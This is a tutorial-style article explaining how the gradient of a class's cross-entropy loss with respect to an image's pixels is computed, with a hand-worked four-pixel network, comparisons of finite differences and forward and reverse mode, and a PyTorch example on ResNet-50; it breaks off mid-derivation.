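# The gradient of a class's cross-entropy loss with respect to the input image, and how automatic differentiation computes it

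## Images, class scores and gradients: the background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the picture through a long series of arithmetic steps. The result depends on the network's weights, millions of adjustable numbers that engineers set by training. They compute how the network's error on labelled pictures would change with each weight, then shift every weight slightly to reduce the error.

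The same computation can be done with the weights of a trained network held fixed and the image treated as the variable. It then gives the input gradient, a list of numbers that describe how a chosen output would change with each pixel value. Researchers use this gradient to map the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive, and to alter images so that the network's answer changes. It is harder to say whether the gradient explains a prediction, and researchers have since done a good deal of work to try to settle that question.

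### The picture as an array of numbers

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. In the usual 8-bit convention, 0 is black and 255 is white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image needs three such grids, for red, green and blue. Together they form an array with a height, a width and a number of channels, which programmers call a tensor. The colour images in a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) are 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

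Full-size networks take larger pictures. One example is *resnet50*, a trained classifier that comes with PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Its preparation steps shrink the picture and cut out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the square contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. "One derivative per pixel" usually means one per number, so three for each pixel of a colour picture.

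The preparation also rescales the pixel values. PyTorch maps the range 0–255 onto 0–1, then subtracts a fixed mean for each channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation (0.485 and 0.229 for red). A red value of 0 becomes about -2.12 and a red value of 255 becomes about 2.25. This affects how to read a gradient later, because a derivative is a rate of change per unit of input. One unit on the rescaled red channel corresponds to about 58 steps on the original scale, which is a large change to a pixel.

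The calculus does not depend on the arrangement of the values in rows and columns. It is often easier to write all 150,528 values as a single vector, x = (x_1, x_2, ..., x_150528), and reshape the derivatives into an image at the end.

### Logits, probabilities and the loss for a chosen class

The classifier uses x to compute one raw score for each class k, called the logit z_k. The ResNet-50 in PyTorch has 1,000 classes, beginning with tench, goldfish and great white shark, so it maps the 150,528 numbers in x to 1,000 logits.

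The simplest way to get a logit is a linear classifier. It multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b_k:

z_k = w_k1 x_1 + w_k2 x_2 + ... + b_k

A deep network chains many steps of roughly this form, with a simple nonlinear operation between them, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without those operations, the chain would be equivalent to a single linear classifier.

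Logits can be any size and of either sign, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / sum_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms add up to 1. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for an image.

| Class | Logit z_k | exp(z_k) | Probability p_k | -log p_k |
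| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tench | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| goldfish | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| great white shark | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 2.408 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. A class's probability can therefore rise while its own logit stays the same. If the goldfish logit fell from 1 to 0 and the tench logit stayed at 2, the tench probability would rise from 0.665 to 0.787.

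The last column is the loss. Cross-entropy is a general measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits a set of target probabilities: multiply the logarithm of each predicted probability by its target, add up, and change the sign. (All logarithms here are natural ones.) If the target puts everything on a single class c, only one term survives:

L_c = -log p_c

This is the class-specific cross-entropy loss. It is 0 when the classifier gives class c a probability of 1, it is 0.69 at a probability of one half and 4.6 at one in a hundred, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A classifier that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes would have a loss of 6.9 for each of them. Substituting the softmax formula gives the same loss in terms of logits:

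L_c = -z_c + log sum_j exp(z_j)

The second term is the same for every class c, so the losses in the table differ by the same amounts as the logits.

In training, c is the correct label, but the formula works for any class. PyTorch's standard implementation, *CrossEntropyLoss*, takes the logits and a class index that the caller supplies, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not that class matches the image. L_c is best read as the loss the network would incur if c were the correct label.

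The investigator chooses the class c. Given a photograph of a tench, one can compute the loss for tench or the loss for goldfish, and ask what change to the photograph would lower that loss. A network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 such losses for every image, each with its own gradient with respect to the image, so specifying a loss gradient requires naming the class.

### Partial derivatives and gradients

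The derivative of a function of one variable is the slope of its graph. In *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, a set of slides for the same Stanford course, Nerrise (2026) approximates it as the change in f(x) when x changes by a small amount h, divided by h.

With two variables there are two slopes. Take

f(a, b) = a² + 3ab

at the point a = 2, b = 1, where f equals 10. Hold b at 1 and raise a to 2.01. The function becomes 10.0701, a rise of 0.0701 for a nudge of 0.01, so the slope in the direction of a is about 7. Now hold a at 2 and raise b to 1.01. The function becomes 10.06, and the slope in the direction of b is 6. These slopes are the partial derivatives of f. "Partial" means only that one variable moves while the others stand still. The rules of calculus give them exactly, as 2a + 3b = 7 and 3a = 6.

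The gradient is the list of partial derivatives, here (7, 6). We can use it to estimate the effect of any small step, including one that changes both variables. Raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.01 should change f by 7 × 0.01 - 6 × 0.01 = 0.01, and the true change is 0.0098. Among all steps of a given tiny length, the one in the direction (7, 6) raises f the most, and the opposite step lowers it the most. A step of length 0.01 along the gradient raises f by about 0.092, compared with 0.07 for a step of the same length that raises only a.

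This holds only near the point where the derivatives are evaluated. If a increases from 2 to 5, the gradient predicts that f will increase by 21, but f increases by 30.

A derivative of zero means that a tiny change in a variable has no effect to first order, but the variable may still be relevant. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with three clusters of points side by side, where the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to another. Only the horizontal position decides the class, yet the gradient of the class probability is zero at the centre of the middle cluster because the probability peaks there. Someone who read the gradient at that point as a list of important variables would wrongly conclude that horizontal position does not matter.

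For an image classifier, the function is L_c or z_c and the variables are the 150,528 pixel values, so the gradient is a list of 150,528 partial derivatives. Estimating the gradient by nudging one pixel value at a time, as with a and b, would take one run of the network for each value, plus one for the unaltered image. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation applies the chain rule from the output back to the input and computes the whole list in one backward pass.

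The loss gradients for different classes constrain each other. Class probabilities must add up to 1, so no change to the image can raise all of them, and therefore none can lower every L_c at once. The sum of the loss gradients, each weighted by its class's probability, is zero at every pixel. With two classes, the loss gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

### Differentiating by the weights or by the picture

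The loss depends on both the image and the weights, and we can differentiate it with respect to either. Nerrise's slides describe the usual case for neural networks, where the function is the loss and its inputs are the weights. In *Visualizing the processing in the input*, part of a deep learning course, Fleuret uses a special symbol to stress that the derivative is with respect to the image and "not as usual" the parameters.

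A linear classifier shows how different the derivatives with respect to weights and pixels are. The logit for class k contains the product w_ki x_i, where w_ki is a weight and x_i is a pixel value. The derivative of this product is x_i with respect to the weight and w_ki with respect to the pixel value. If x_i is 0, a small change to the weight has no effect on the logit for this image, while a small change to the pixel value may have a large effect.

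Training changes the weights while each picture and its correct label stay fixed, so it uses the gradient with respect to the weights. For PyTorch's ResNet-50, that gradient has 25,557,032 entries, one per weight (counting constants such as b_k as weights). Training software averages these gradients over a batch of pictures, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats.

Probing a network means holding its weights fixed and examining how the output responds to the image. The gradient with respect to the image has 150,528 entries, about 170 times fewer than the gradient with respect to the weights. It has the same shape as the image, so it can be displayed as one. Probing doesn't require knowing the correct label or changing anything afterwards, although one may choose to alter the image along the gradient.

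The sign of a gradient entry gives the direction of the effect of raising that pixel value slightly, and its absolute size gives the strength of the effect per unit of change. A positive entry in the gradient of z_c means that raising the pixel value slightly would raise the logit of class c. In the gradient of L_c, a positive entry means that the same change would make class c less probable, because a higher loss means a lower probability.

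For a linear classifier, the gradient of the logit for class c is the list of weights for that class, so it is the same for every image. A nonlinear classifier's gradient can vary between inputs, and the variation can be informative. Baehrens and colleagues found an example outside images. They trained a classifier on counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations, then computed the gradient of the predicted probability for each of 4,512 test compounds. One of the substructures, the epoxide group, is a known cause of mutations. The derivative with respect to the epoxide count was positive for almost all non-steroids containing the group, but just below zero for almost all steroids containing it. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides. No one had given the classifier this exception as a rule, and a single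 importance score for epoxides, averaged over all compounds, would have hidden it.

Fleuret describes one way to probe a network without derivatives, which is to cover a patch of the image, record how much the output changes, and repeat this with the patch in other positions. This method measures the effect of a large change to the image, whereas the gradient measures the effect of a tiny one. It also requires a separate run of the network for each patch position.

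### Early uses of the input gradient

The use of input gradients to study trained classifiers developed between 2009 and 2013. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (June 2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues fixed the weights of a trained network, started from random pixels, and repeatedly moved the image along the gradient of one internal unit's activation until the activation stopped rising. That December, Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of a class probability at a single data point, which they called an explanation vector. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman credited both papers and applied the two ideas to a large image network with 1,000 classes, where they differentiated the logit. None of the three papers differentiated the cross-entropy loss, but the explanation vector comes closest to its gradient. Since L_c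 = -log p_c, the loss gradient equals the gradient of p_c divided by -p_c. It therefore points in the opposite direction to the probability gradient and grows relative to it as the class becomes less probable.

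## A four-pixel classifier differentiated by hand

The loss gradient for PyTorch's ResNet-50 has 150,528 entries, far too many to work out on paper. A classifier that takes four grey pixels as input has a gradient with only four entries, which can be worked out in a few minutes with a pocket calculator. Software differentiates the large network by the same steps.

### From the pixels to the loss

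On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, the image has two mid-grey pixels, a white one and a black one:

x = (0.5, 1, 0, 0.5)

The classifier has three hidden units between the pixels and the logits. Unit j computes a weighted sum of the pixels, a_j, with no added constant. It then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero, to get the hidden value h_j.

| Hidden unit | Weights on the four pixels | Weighted sum a_j | Hidden value h_j |
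| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 0, -1 | 0.5 + 2 + 0 - 0.5 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | -1, 1, 1, 0 | -0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0, -1, 1, 1 | 0 - 1 + 0 + 0.5 = -0.5 | 0 |

Each logit is a weighted sum of the three hidden values.

| Class | Weights on the hidden values | Logit z_k | Probability p_k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.245 |
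| 3 | 0.5, -2, 1 | 1 - 1 + 0 = 0 | 0.090 |

These logits are the same as in the earlier example with the tench, the goldfish and the shark, so the probabilities are too. Class 1 has the highest probability. If the investigator chooses class 2, the loss is L_2 = -log 0.245 = 1.408. We want to find how fast this loss changes with the brightness of each pixel.

### From the loss back to the pixels

A pixel affects the loss only through the weighted sums, the hidden values and the logits. To find the derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each path from the pixel to the loss, then adds the products. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation applies this rule starting from the loss and working back to the pixels.

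The logits come first. The loss is L_2 = -z_2 + log sum_j exp(z_j), and the derivative of the second term with respect to z_k is the probability p_k. The first term contributes -1 for class 2 and nothing for the other classes. The derivatives are therefore the probabilities minus a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place of the chosen class and 0 everywhere else:

(0.665, 0.245, 0.090) - (0, 1, 0) = (0.665, -0.755, 0.090)

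Raising the logit of class 2 lowers the loss, and raising either of the other logits increases it. The three derivatives add up to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The next step is to the hidden values. Hidden unit 1 feeds logit 1 with a weight of 1, logit 2 with a weight of 0 and logit 3 with a weight of 0.5, so its derivative is the sum of three products. The other two units work in the same way. (The results here come from unrounded numbers, so a last digit may differ from what the rounded ones give.)

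- Unit 1: 1 × 0.665 + 0 × (-0.755) + 0.5 × 0.090 = 0.710
- Unit 2: 0 × 0.665 + 2 × (-0.755) - 2 × 0.090 = -1.691
- Unit 3: 2 × 0.665 + 1 × (-0.755) + 1 × 0.090 = 0.665

The forward pass read the logit weights along the rows of the table, and this step reads them down the columns.

The next step is the ReLU, whose slope is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. The sums for units 1 and 2 are positive, so their derivatives pass through unchanged. The sum for unit 3 is -0.5, and a tiny change to it would leave the hidden value at zero, so the 0.665 is multiplied by 0. The derivatives with respect to the weighted sums are therefore (0.710, -1.691, 0).

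The last step reads the hidden weights down their columns:

- Pixel 1: 1 × 0.710 - 1 × (-1.691) = 2.401
- Pixel 2: 2 × 0.710 + 1 × (-1.691) = -0.270
- Pixel 3: 0 × 0.710 + 1 × (-1.691) = -1.691
- Pixel 4: -1 × 0.710 + 0 × (-1.691) = -0.710

The loss gradient is (2.401, -0.270, -1.691, -0.710). Slightly darkening pixel 1, or slightly brightening any of the other three, would make class 2 more probable.

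Brighter pixels do not necessarily have larger entries in the gradient. Pixel 2 is the brightest but has the smallest entry in magnitude, because its effects through the two hidden units mostly cancel. Brightening it raises the loss at a rate of 1.421 through hidden unit 1 and lowers it at a rate of 1.691 through hidden unit 2. Pixel 3 is black and added nothing to any sum in the forward pass, but its entry is the second largest.

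### The vector-Jacobian product

All of these backward steps have the same form. For a step with several inputs and several outputs, the Jacobian is the matrix of all its partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. The Jacobian of a layer of weighted sums is just its table of weights. The Jacobian of the ReLU step has the slopes 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each backward step takes a row of derivatives with respect to a step's outputs, multiplies it by the step's Jacobian, and so obtains the derivatives with respect to the step's inputs. This operation is a vector-Jacobian product. If V stands for the logit weights, R for the ReLU slopes and W for the hidden weights, the whole backward pass is

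(0.665, -0.755, 0.090) × V × R × W = (2.401, -0.270, -1.691, -0.710)

The method also works beyond neural networks. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin et al., 2015) explains that every numerical computation is ultimately a composition of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, whose derivatives are known. A program with a derivative rule for each operation can differentiate any combination of them.

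The program can also do this without writing out a Jacobian, as *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) points out. For a layer with a million hidden units, the Jacobian of the ReLU step would have a trillion entries, nearly all zero. The program only has to set the derivatives of the inactive units to zero.

ReLU has no slope at zero, so software has to assign one. *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) uses 0. The choice would matter if pixel 1 had the value 1, because the weighted sum for hidden unit 2 would then be 0. Brightening the pixel would leave unit 2 inactive and darkening it would activate the unit, so the loss would have a different slope on each side. With the ReLU slope set to 0, the backward pass would give the slope for brightening. None of the sums in the actual example is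 zero, so its gradient is exact.

The Finnish computer scientist Seppo Linnainmaa worked out reverse mode in 1970 to estimate how rounding errors within a long calculation affect its result, which requires the derivative of the result with respect to every intermediate value. In the four-pixel network, an error of 0.001 in the first hidden value would change the loss by about 0.0007, since the derivative there is 0.710. Linnainmaa did not promote his method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it attracted little notice for years, as Griewank recounts in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012). Griewank also credits earlier work in chemical engineering and several later rediscoveries, including his own in 1987. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, is a special case of reverse mode.

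### Checking a pixel by finite differences

One can check an entry of the gradient by changing the corresponding pixel slightly and running the classifier again. If pixel 1 goes from 0.5 to 0.51, the logits become 2.01, 0.98 and 0.025, and the loss rises from 1.40761 to 1.43172. Dividing the rise by 0.01 gives 2.411, close to the 2.401 from the backward pass. This is a finite-difference estimate, the simplest kind of numerical differentiation, and its accuracy depends on the step size.

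| Amount added to pixel 1 | New loss L_2 | Estimated derivative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.24131 | 1.834 |
| 0.1 | 1.65751 | 2.499 |
| 0.01 | 1.43172 | 2.411 |
| 0.001 | 1.41001 | 2.402 |

The step of 1 is much too large, because hidden unit 2 switches off partway through it and the loss starts to follow a different curve. The estimates improve as the step shrinks, until it becomes too small for the computer's limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.00000001 to 0.5 gives 0.5 again, so the loss would not change and the estimated derivative would be zero.

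A large step gives an error because the loss curves, and a small step gives one because of rounding. Sapienza, Bolibar and colleagues (2024) call this tradeoff the "stepsize dilemma" in *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations*. A partial remedy is to step the pixel both up and down and divide the difference between the two losses by twice the step. For pixel 1 and a step of 0.01, this central difference is within 0.00005 of the exact derivative, but it needs two new runs of the classifier for each pixel instead of one.

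Automatic differentiation has no step size to choose. It applies exact derivative rules to each operation, so the only errors left come from floating-point arithmetic. Finite differences are still a good way to check a few entries of the gradient, since a mistake in a backward rule is unlikely to produce a value that matches the finite-difference estimate.

### Formulas and numbers

Symbolic differentiation, which computer algebra systems use, is another exact method. It takes a function's formula and produces a formula for the derivative. For the four-pixel classifier, it would need an expression for L_2 in terms of x_1, x_2, x_3 and x_4, with separate cases for up to eight combinations of active hidden units. The backward pass above dealt only with the combination that occurred for this image.

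Derivative formulas can also become very long. In their 2015 survey, Baydin and colleagues illustrate this "expression swell" with a function that starts as x and repeatedly replaces the current value l with 4l(1 - l). After three rounds the function is a single product of a few brackets, but its derivative, taken straight from the product rule, is a sum of four such products, and it gets longer with further rounds.

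Automatic differentiation avoids the long formula by working with numbers from the start. For x = 0.2, the successive values are 0.64, 0.9216 and about 0.2890. Each round multiplies the derivative by 4(1 - 2l), where l is the value before the round, so the derivative goes from 1 to 2.4, then to -2.688, then to about 9.066. Each round needs only the current value and derivative, however many rounds there are. The result is valid only at x = 0.2, but an input gradient is always computed at one particular image.

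Laue (2019), in *On the Equivalence of Automatic and Symbolic Differentiation*, disputes this contrast, arguing that reverse mode and symbolic differentiation carry out the same operations and that the usual claim about expression swell is false. The disagreement depends largely on what counts as symbolic differentiation. Symbolic tools produce enormous formulas if they write out a repeated subexpression every time it occurs, but they can avoid this by naming the subexpression and reusing it. Sapienza and colleagues keep the distinction but describe forward mode, a relative of reverse mode, as symbolic differentiation with a particular way of sharing subexpressions. All of them agree that the two methods give the same gradient.

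### The weight gradients come from the same pass

The backward pass for the pixels already computes nearly everything required for training. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the derivative at the output end of its connection times the value at the input end. For example, the derivative for the weight from hidden unit 1 to logit 2 is -0.755 × 2 = -1.511. For the hidden weights, multiplying each of the derivatives (0.710, -1.691, 0) by each of the pixel values (0.5, 1, 0, 0.5) gives the following table.

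| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights into unit 1 | 0.355 | 0.710 | 0 | 0.355 |
| Weights into unit 2 | -0.845 | -1.691 | 0 | -0.845 |
| Weights into unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column for pixel 3 is all zeros because that pixel is black.

These counts exclude the softmax. The forward pass takes 21 multiplications, 12 for the hidden units and 9 for the logits. In the backward pass, the weight derivatives take another 21, and carrying the derivatives from the logits to the hidden values takes 9. For training, the backward pass can stop after these 30 multiplications. The pixel gradient requires one more vector-Jacobian product, at the first layer, which takes 12. A backward pass that computes only the pixel gradient can skip the weight derivatives, so it takes 9 + 12 = 21 multiplications, as many as the forward pass.

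The same count applies to large networks. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that each layer's backward pass has two calculations, one for the layer's weights and one for its input, and that each takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. Training doesn't require the second calculation for the first layer, because only the image comes before it. When Epoch AI counted the operations with a profiler, the first layer's backward pass took as many as its forward pass, and every other layer's backward pass took twice as many as its forward pass.

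How much computation the extra product adds therefore depends on the size of the first layer. One of Epoch AI's test networks connects 224 × 224 × 3 input values directly to 4,096 hidden units, and that first layer holds more than 99.9% of the network's weights. Computing the pixel gradient as well would roughly double the computation in this network's backward pass. Most image classifiers are deep convolutional networks, in which the first layer is a small part of the network, so the extra product adds little computation.

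### The same chain from the other end

The chain rule works just as well from the pixels towards the loss. This is forward mode. It picks one pixel and computes, alongside each value in the forward pass, the derivative of that value with respect to the pixel. For pixel 1, the derivatives of the three weighted sums are 1, -1 and 0. The ReLU step leaves them as they are. The derivatives of the logits are then 1, -2 and 2.5, and the derivative of the loss is

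0.665 × 1 - 0.755 × (-2) + 0.090 × 2.5 = 2.401

This is the right answer for pixel 1. The other three pixels need a run each.

Both modes multiply the same matrices, but in a different order. Reverse mode starts with the row of three derivatives at the loss end, so every intermediate result is a single row, and the pixel gradient takes 21 multiplications. Forward mode for all four pixels first combines the two weight tables, which takes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 multiplications, and then applies the row of three, which takes 12 more, for a total of 48. Adding pixels increases the work at every layer in forward mode, but only at the last step in reverse mode.

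Forward mode can also compute the joint effect of any combination of pixel changes in one run. If all four pixels brighten at the same rate, the loss changes at -0.270 times that rate, where -0.270 is the sum of the four gradient entries. This sum isn't enough to recover the individual entries.

In *Gradients without Backpropagation*, Baydin and colleagues estimate the gradient by running forward mode in a random direction v and multiplying the resulting number by v. They prove that this "forward gradient" is correct on average, and in some of their tests it made training up to twice as fast. It is much less useful for picturing the gradient, because any single estimate is just the random vector multiplied by a number, which would look like noise as an image. If each entry of v is 1 or -1 at random, the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the estimate (-0.270, -0.270, -0.270, -0.270), and the direction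 (1, -1, -1, -1) gives (5.072, -5.072, -5.072, -5.072). The average over all 16 such directions is the true gradient.

### The bill for 150,528 inputs

For four pixels, all of these methods are cheap. For a full-size picture the number of runs decides the matter.

| Method | Runs for 4 pixels | Runs for 150,528 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite differences, one-sided | 5 forward passes | 150,529 forward passes |
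| Finite differences, central | 8 forward passes | 301,056 forward passes |
| Forward mode | 4 forward-mode runs | 150,528 forward-mode runs |
| Reverse mode | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

If a forward pass took a hundredth of a second, one-sided finite differences would take about 25 minutes to compute the gradient for one image, while reverse mode would take a few hundredths of a second.

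The exact multiple depends on which operations one counts. Baydin and colleagues' survey cites a textbook by Griewank and Walther for the general result that computing the gradient of a single output takes less than 6 times as many operations as computing the output, and typically 2 to 3 times as many, however many inputs there are. For calculations made up of additions and multiplications, Griewank gives a factor of exactly 3 if one counts only the multiplications. The four-pixel network matches this factor. Its forward pass uses 21 multiplications and its backward pass uses 42, if the backward pass covers all the weights and pixels, for a total of 63, or 3 times 21. Bolte and colleagues proved a bound of 5 for programs that contain ReLU, which the older theory did not cover because of the kink at zero. Their bound for forward mode grows with the number of inputs.

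Running times tend to be less favourable than operation counts because computers also spend time moving data in and out of memory. In 2022 Baydin and colleagues quoted typical factors of 5 to 10 for reverse mode and 1 to 3 for a single forward-mode run, but warned that these vary widely between programs. Even a factor of 10 is far smaller than 150,528.

The survey also reports measured times for reverse mode, forward mode and finite differences on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. With one variable, reverse mode was the slowest, taking 1.5 times as long as evaluating the formula itself. With 50 variables, it took 2.0 times as long as the formula, compared with 7.7 times for forward mode and 28.6 times for finite differences.

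The advantage of reverse mode depends on having a single output. Griewank points out that the small amount of work needed for a gradient has no counterpart for a full Jacobian. Computing the gradients of all 1,000 class losses for one picture requires a separate vector-Jacobian product for each loss. They can all share one forward pass, but the work of the backward pass grows about a thousandfold. Forward mode would take even more work because it would need 150,528 runs.

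### The price in memory

The backward pass uses numbers from the forward pass, starting with those computed last. In the four-pixel example, the pixel gradient required the three probabilities and a record of which hidden units were active. The weight gradients also required the hidden values and the pixel values. A program has to keep all of these until the backward pass has used them, which is why PyTorch records operations as the forward pass runs.

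Ye (2026) notes in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* that forward mode can discard a value and its derivative as soon as the next operations have used them. In the simplest form of reverse mode, storage grows with the number of operations in the forward pass, so a deeper network needs more memory for its gradient even if the image stays the same size.

Recomputing values instead of storing them saves some of that memory but takes more time. The four-pixel program could discard its hidden values and recompute them from the pixels during the backward pass, using 12 extra multiplications. In larger programs, this technique is called checkpointing. The program stores the values at a few points along the chain and recomputes the values in between. Griewank describes schemes in which both the extra memory and the extra computing time grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

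## The same calculation in PyTorch on a pretrained network

The program below applies the backward pass from the four-pixel example to ResNet-50 in about twenty lines of Python. It takes a photograph of a tench and computes the gradient of the goldfish loss with respect to the pixels. The trained network and the resizing functions come from torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images.

```python
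import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from PIL import Image
from torchvision.models import resnet50, ResNet50_Weights
from torchvision.transforms.functional import center_crop, pil_to_tensor, resize

model = resnet50(weights=ResNet50_Weights.DEFAULT)
model.eval()
model.requires_grad_(False)

photo = Image.open("tench.jpg").convert("RGB")
photo = center_crop(resize(photo, 232), 224)
image = pil_to_tensor(photo).float().div(255).unsqueeze(0)
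image.requires_grad_(True)

mean = torch.tensor([0.485, 0.456, 0.406]).view(1, 3, 1, 1)
std = torch.tensor([0.229, 0.224, 0.225]).view(1, 3, 1, 1)
logits = model((image - mean) / std)

c = 1  # goldfish
loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, torch.tensor([c]))
(gradient,) = torch.autograd.grad(loss, image)
```

PyTorch (2026) released version 2.14 in September, but the program uses only long-standing functions.

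The first line after the imports loads ResNet-50 with its trained weights. The network starts in training mode, and `model.eval()` switches it to evaluation mode. The mode affects the network's batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the values in each channel. In evaluation mode, these layers use means and variances stored during training, so the logits for one picture do not depend on the other pictures in the batch.

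`model.requires_grad_(False)` freezes the weights, so PyTorch treats them as constants and computes no derivatives with respect to them. It still uses their values when it applies the chain rule from the logits back to the pixels.

The next lines shrink the picture until its shorter side is 232 pixels long, cut out the central square, and turn the result into a tensor of whole numbers from 0 to 255. `float()` converts these to floating-point numbers, `div(255)` puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, and `unsqueeze(0)` adds a dimension at the front, because the network takes a batch of pictures and this batch has only one. The conversion to floating point is necessary because, according to PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016), gradients are available only for floating-point and complex tensors. Setting `requires_grad` on the original whole numbers would raise an error.

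`image.requires_grad_(True)` marks the image as a variable to differentiate with respect to. This call comes before the normalisation, so PyTorch records the subtraction of the mean and the division by the standard deviation along with the network's operations. The gradient is therefore with respect to pixel values between 0 and 1.

`F.cross_entropy` takes the logits and the index of the chosen class, and returns L_c. The index goes in a tensor because the function takes one index per picture. The last line computes the gradient with `torch.autograd.grad`, which returns a tuple because it can differentiate with respect to several tensors at once. The brackets and comma on the left extract the tuple's only element. `gradient` has the shape 1 × 3 × 224 × 224, with one derivative for each of the 150,528 values in `image`.

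To differentiate the logit instead of the loss, only the last line has to change:

```python
(gradient,) = torch.autograd.grad(logits[0, c], image)
```

`logits[0, c]` is z_c for the only image in the batch. Computing both gradients from one forward pass requires adding `retain_graph=True` to the first call, because PyTorch otherwise frees the stored values after using them.

### What the forward pass leaves behind

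*Autograd mechanics* describes how PyTorch prepares for the backward pass. While PyTorch computes the logits, it also builds a graph of function objects, one for each operation with at least one input that requires a gradient. Each object holds its operation's backward rule and any values the rule needs. The result of a recorded operation points to the corresponding object through its `grad_fn` attribute. That object's `next_functions` list links to the objects for the preceding operations.

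The backward pass starts at `loss.grad_fn` and follows these links. For the program above, part of the chain looks like this:

| Recorded function | Forward operation | Effect on the derivatives in the backward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `NllLossBackward0` | pick log p_c and change its sign | puts -1 at class c and 0 elsewhere |
| `LogSoftmaxBackward0` | turn logits into log-probabilities | gives the probabilities minus the one-hot vector |
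| `AddmmBackward0` | last layer of weighted sums | multiplies by the layer's weights |
| `ReluBackward0` | ReLU (many times) | sets the derivatives of inactive units to zero |
| `ConvolutionBackward0` | convolution (many times) | multiplies by the convolution's weights |
| `DivBackward0` | divide by the standard deviation | divides by the standard deviation |
| `SubBackward0` | subtract the mean | changes nothing |

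The first two rows together produce the vector (0.665, -0.755, 0.090) from the four-pixel example. A caller can also supply such a vector directly through the `grad_outputs` argument of `torch.autograd.grad`. Passing `logits` as the output and the probabilities minus the one-hot vector as `grad_outputs` gives the loss gradient without calling `cross_entropy`.

PyTorch builds a new graph in every forward pass. If the code contains an `if` statement or a loop, the graph includes only the operations that ran for the current image. PyTorch therefore differentiates only those operations, just as the hand calculation covered only the hidden units that were active for its image.

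### Why the image gets no gradient by default

PyTorch's main use is training, which requires derivatives with respect to weights. By default, `requires_grad` is therefore on for a network's weights and off for other new tensors, including images.

Silver demonstrates this in *Understanding requires_grad, retain_grad, Leaf, and Non-leaf Tensors* with a network that has three inputs and two outputs. All the inputs, weights, added constants and target values are 1, and the loss is the mean squared error. After the backward pass, the stored gradient is 3 for every weight and `None` for the inputs, because their `requires_grad` flag was off and PyTorch did not compute their derivatives. Each output is 4, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each output is 3. Every input feeds both outputs with a weight of 1, so the derivative with respect to each input is 3 + 3 = 6.

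By default, PyTorch stores gradients only on leaf tensors, the ones that no recorded operation produced, so the flag alone doesn't guarantee that a tensor's gradient will be stored. The backward pass also computes derivatives for many intermediate tensors, such as the hidden values, but discards them after using them. In the program above, `image` is a leaf because the operations that made it all ran before the flag was on. The normalised image is not a leaf, so keeping its gradient would require giving it a name and calling `retain_grad()` on it before the backward pass.

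### backward() and autograd.grad

Most PyTorch code computes gradients with `backward()`. It would replace the last line of the program with two:

```python
loss.backward()
gradient = image.grad
```

`backward()` and `torch.autograd.grad` give the same numbers. `backward()` adds the derivatives to the `.grad` attribute of every leaf tensor that requires gradients, whereas `torch.autograd.grad` returns the derivatives for the listed inputs and leaves every `.grad` attribute unchanged.

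If the weights are not frozen, `backward()` also stores 25,557,032 weight derivatives, which take up about 102 megabytes at four bytes each. If someone then resumes training without clearing them, the first update will also push the network towards classifying this tench as a goldfish. Either freezing the weights or using `torch.autograd.grad` prevents this. The program does both, and the freezing will still protect the weights' gradients if someone adds a `backward()` call later.

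`torch.autograd.grad` can also differentiate with respect to a non-leaf tensor if it is part of the recorded computation. This makes it the better choice for probing a network, although `backward()` is fine for a single image if the old gradients are cleared before each call.

### The scale of the pixels

Suppose v is a pixel value on the scale from 0 to 1 and u is the normalised value that enters the network:

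u = (v - m) / s

The mean m is a constant, so it has no effect on the slope. Raising v by a small amount raises u by that amount divided by s. By the chain rule,

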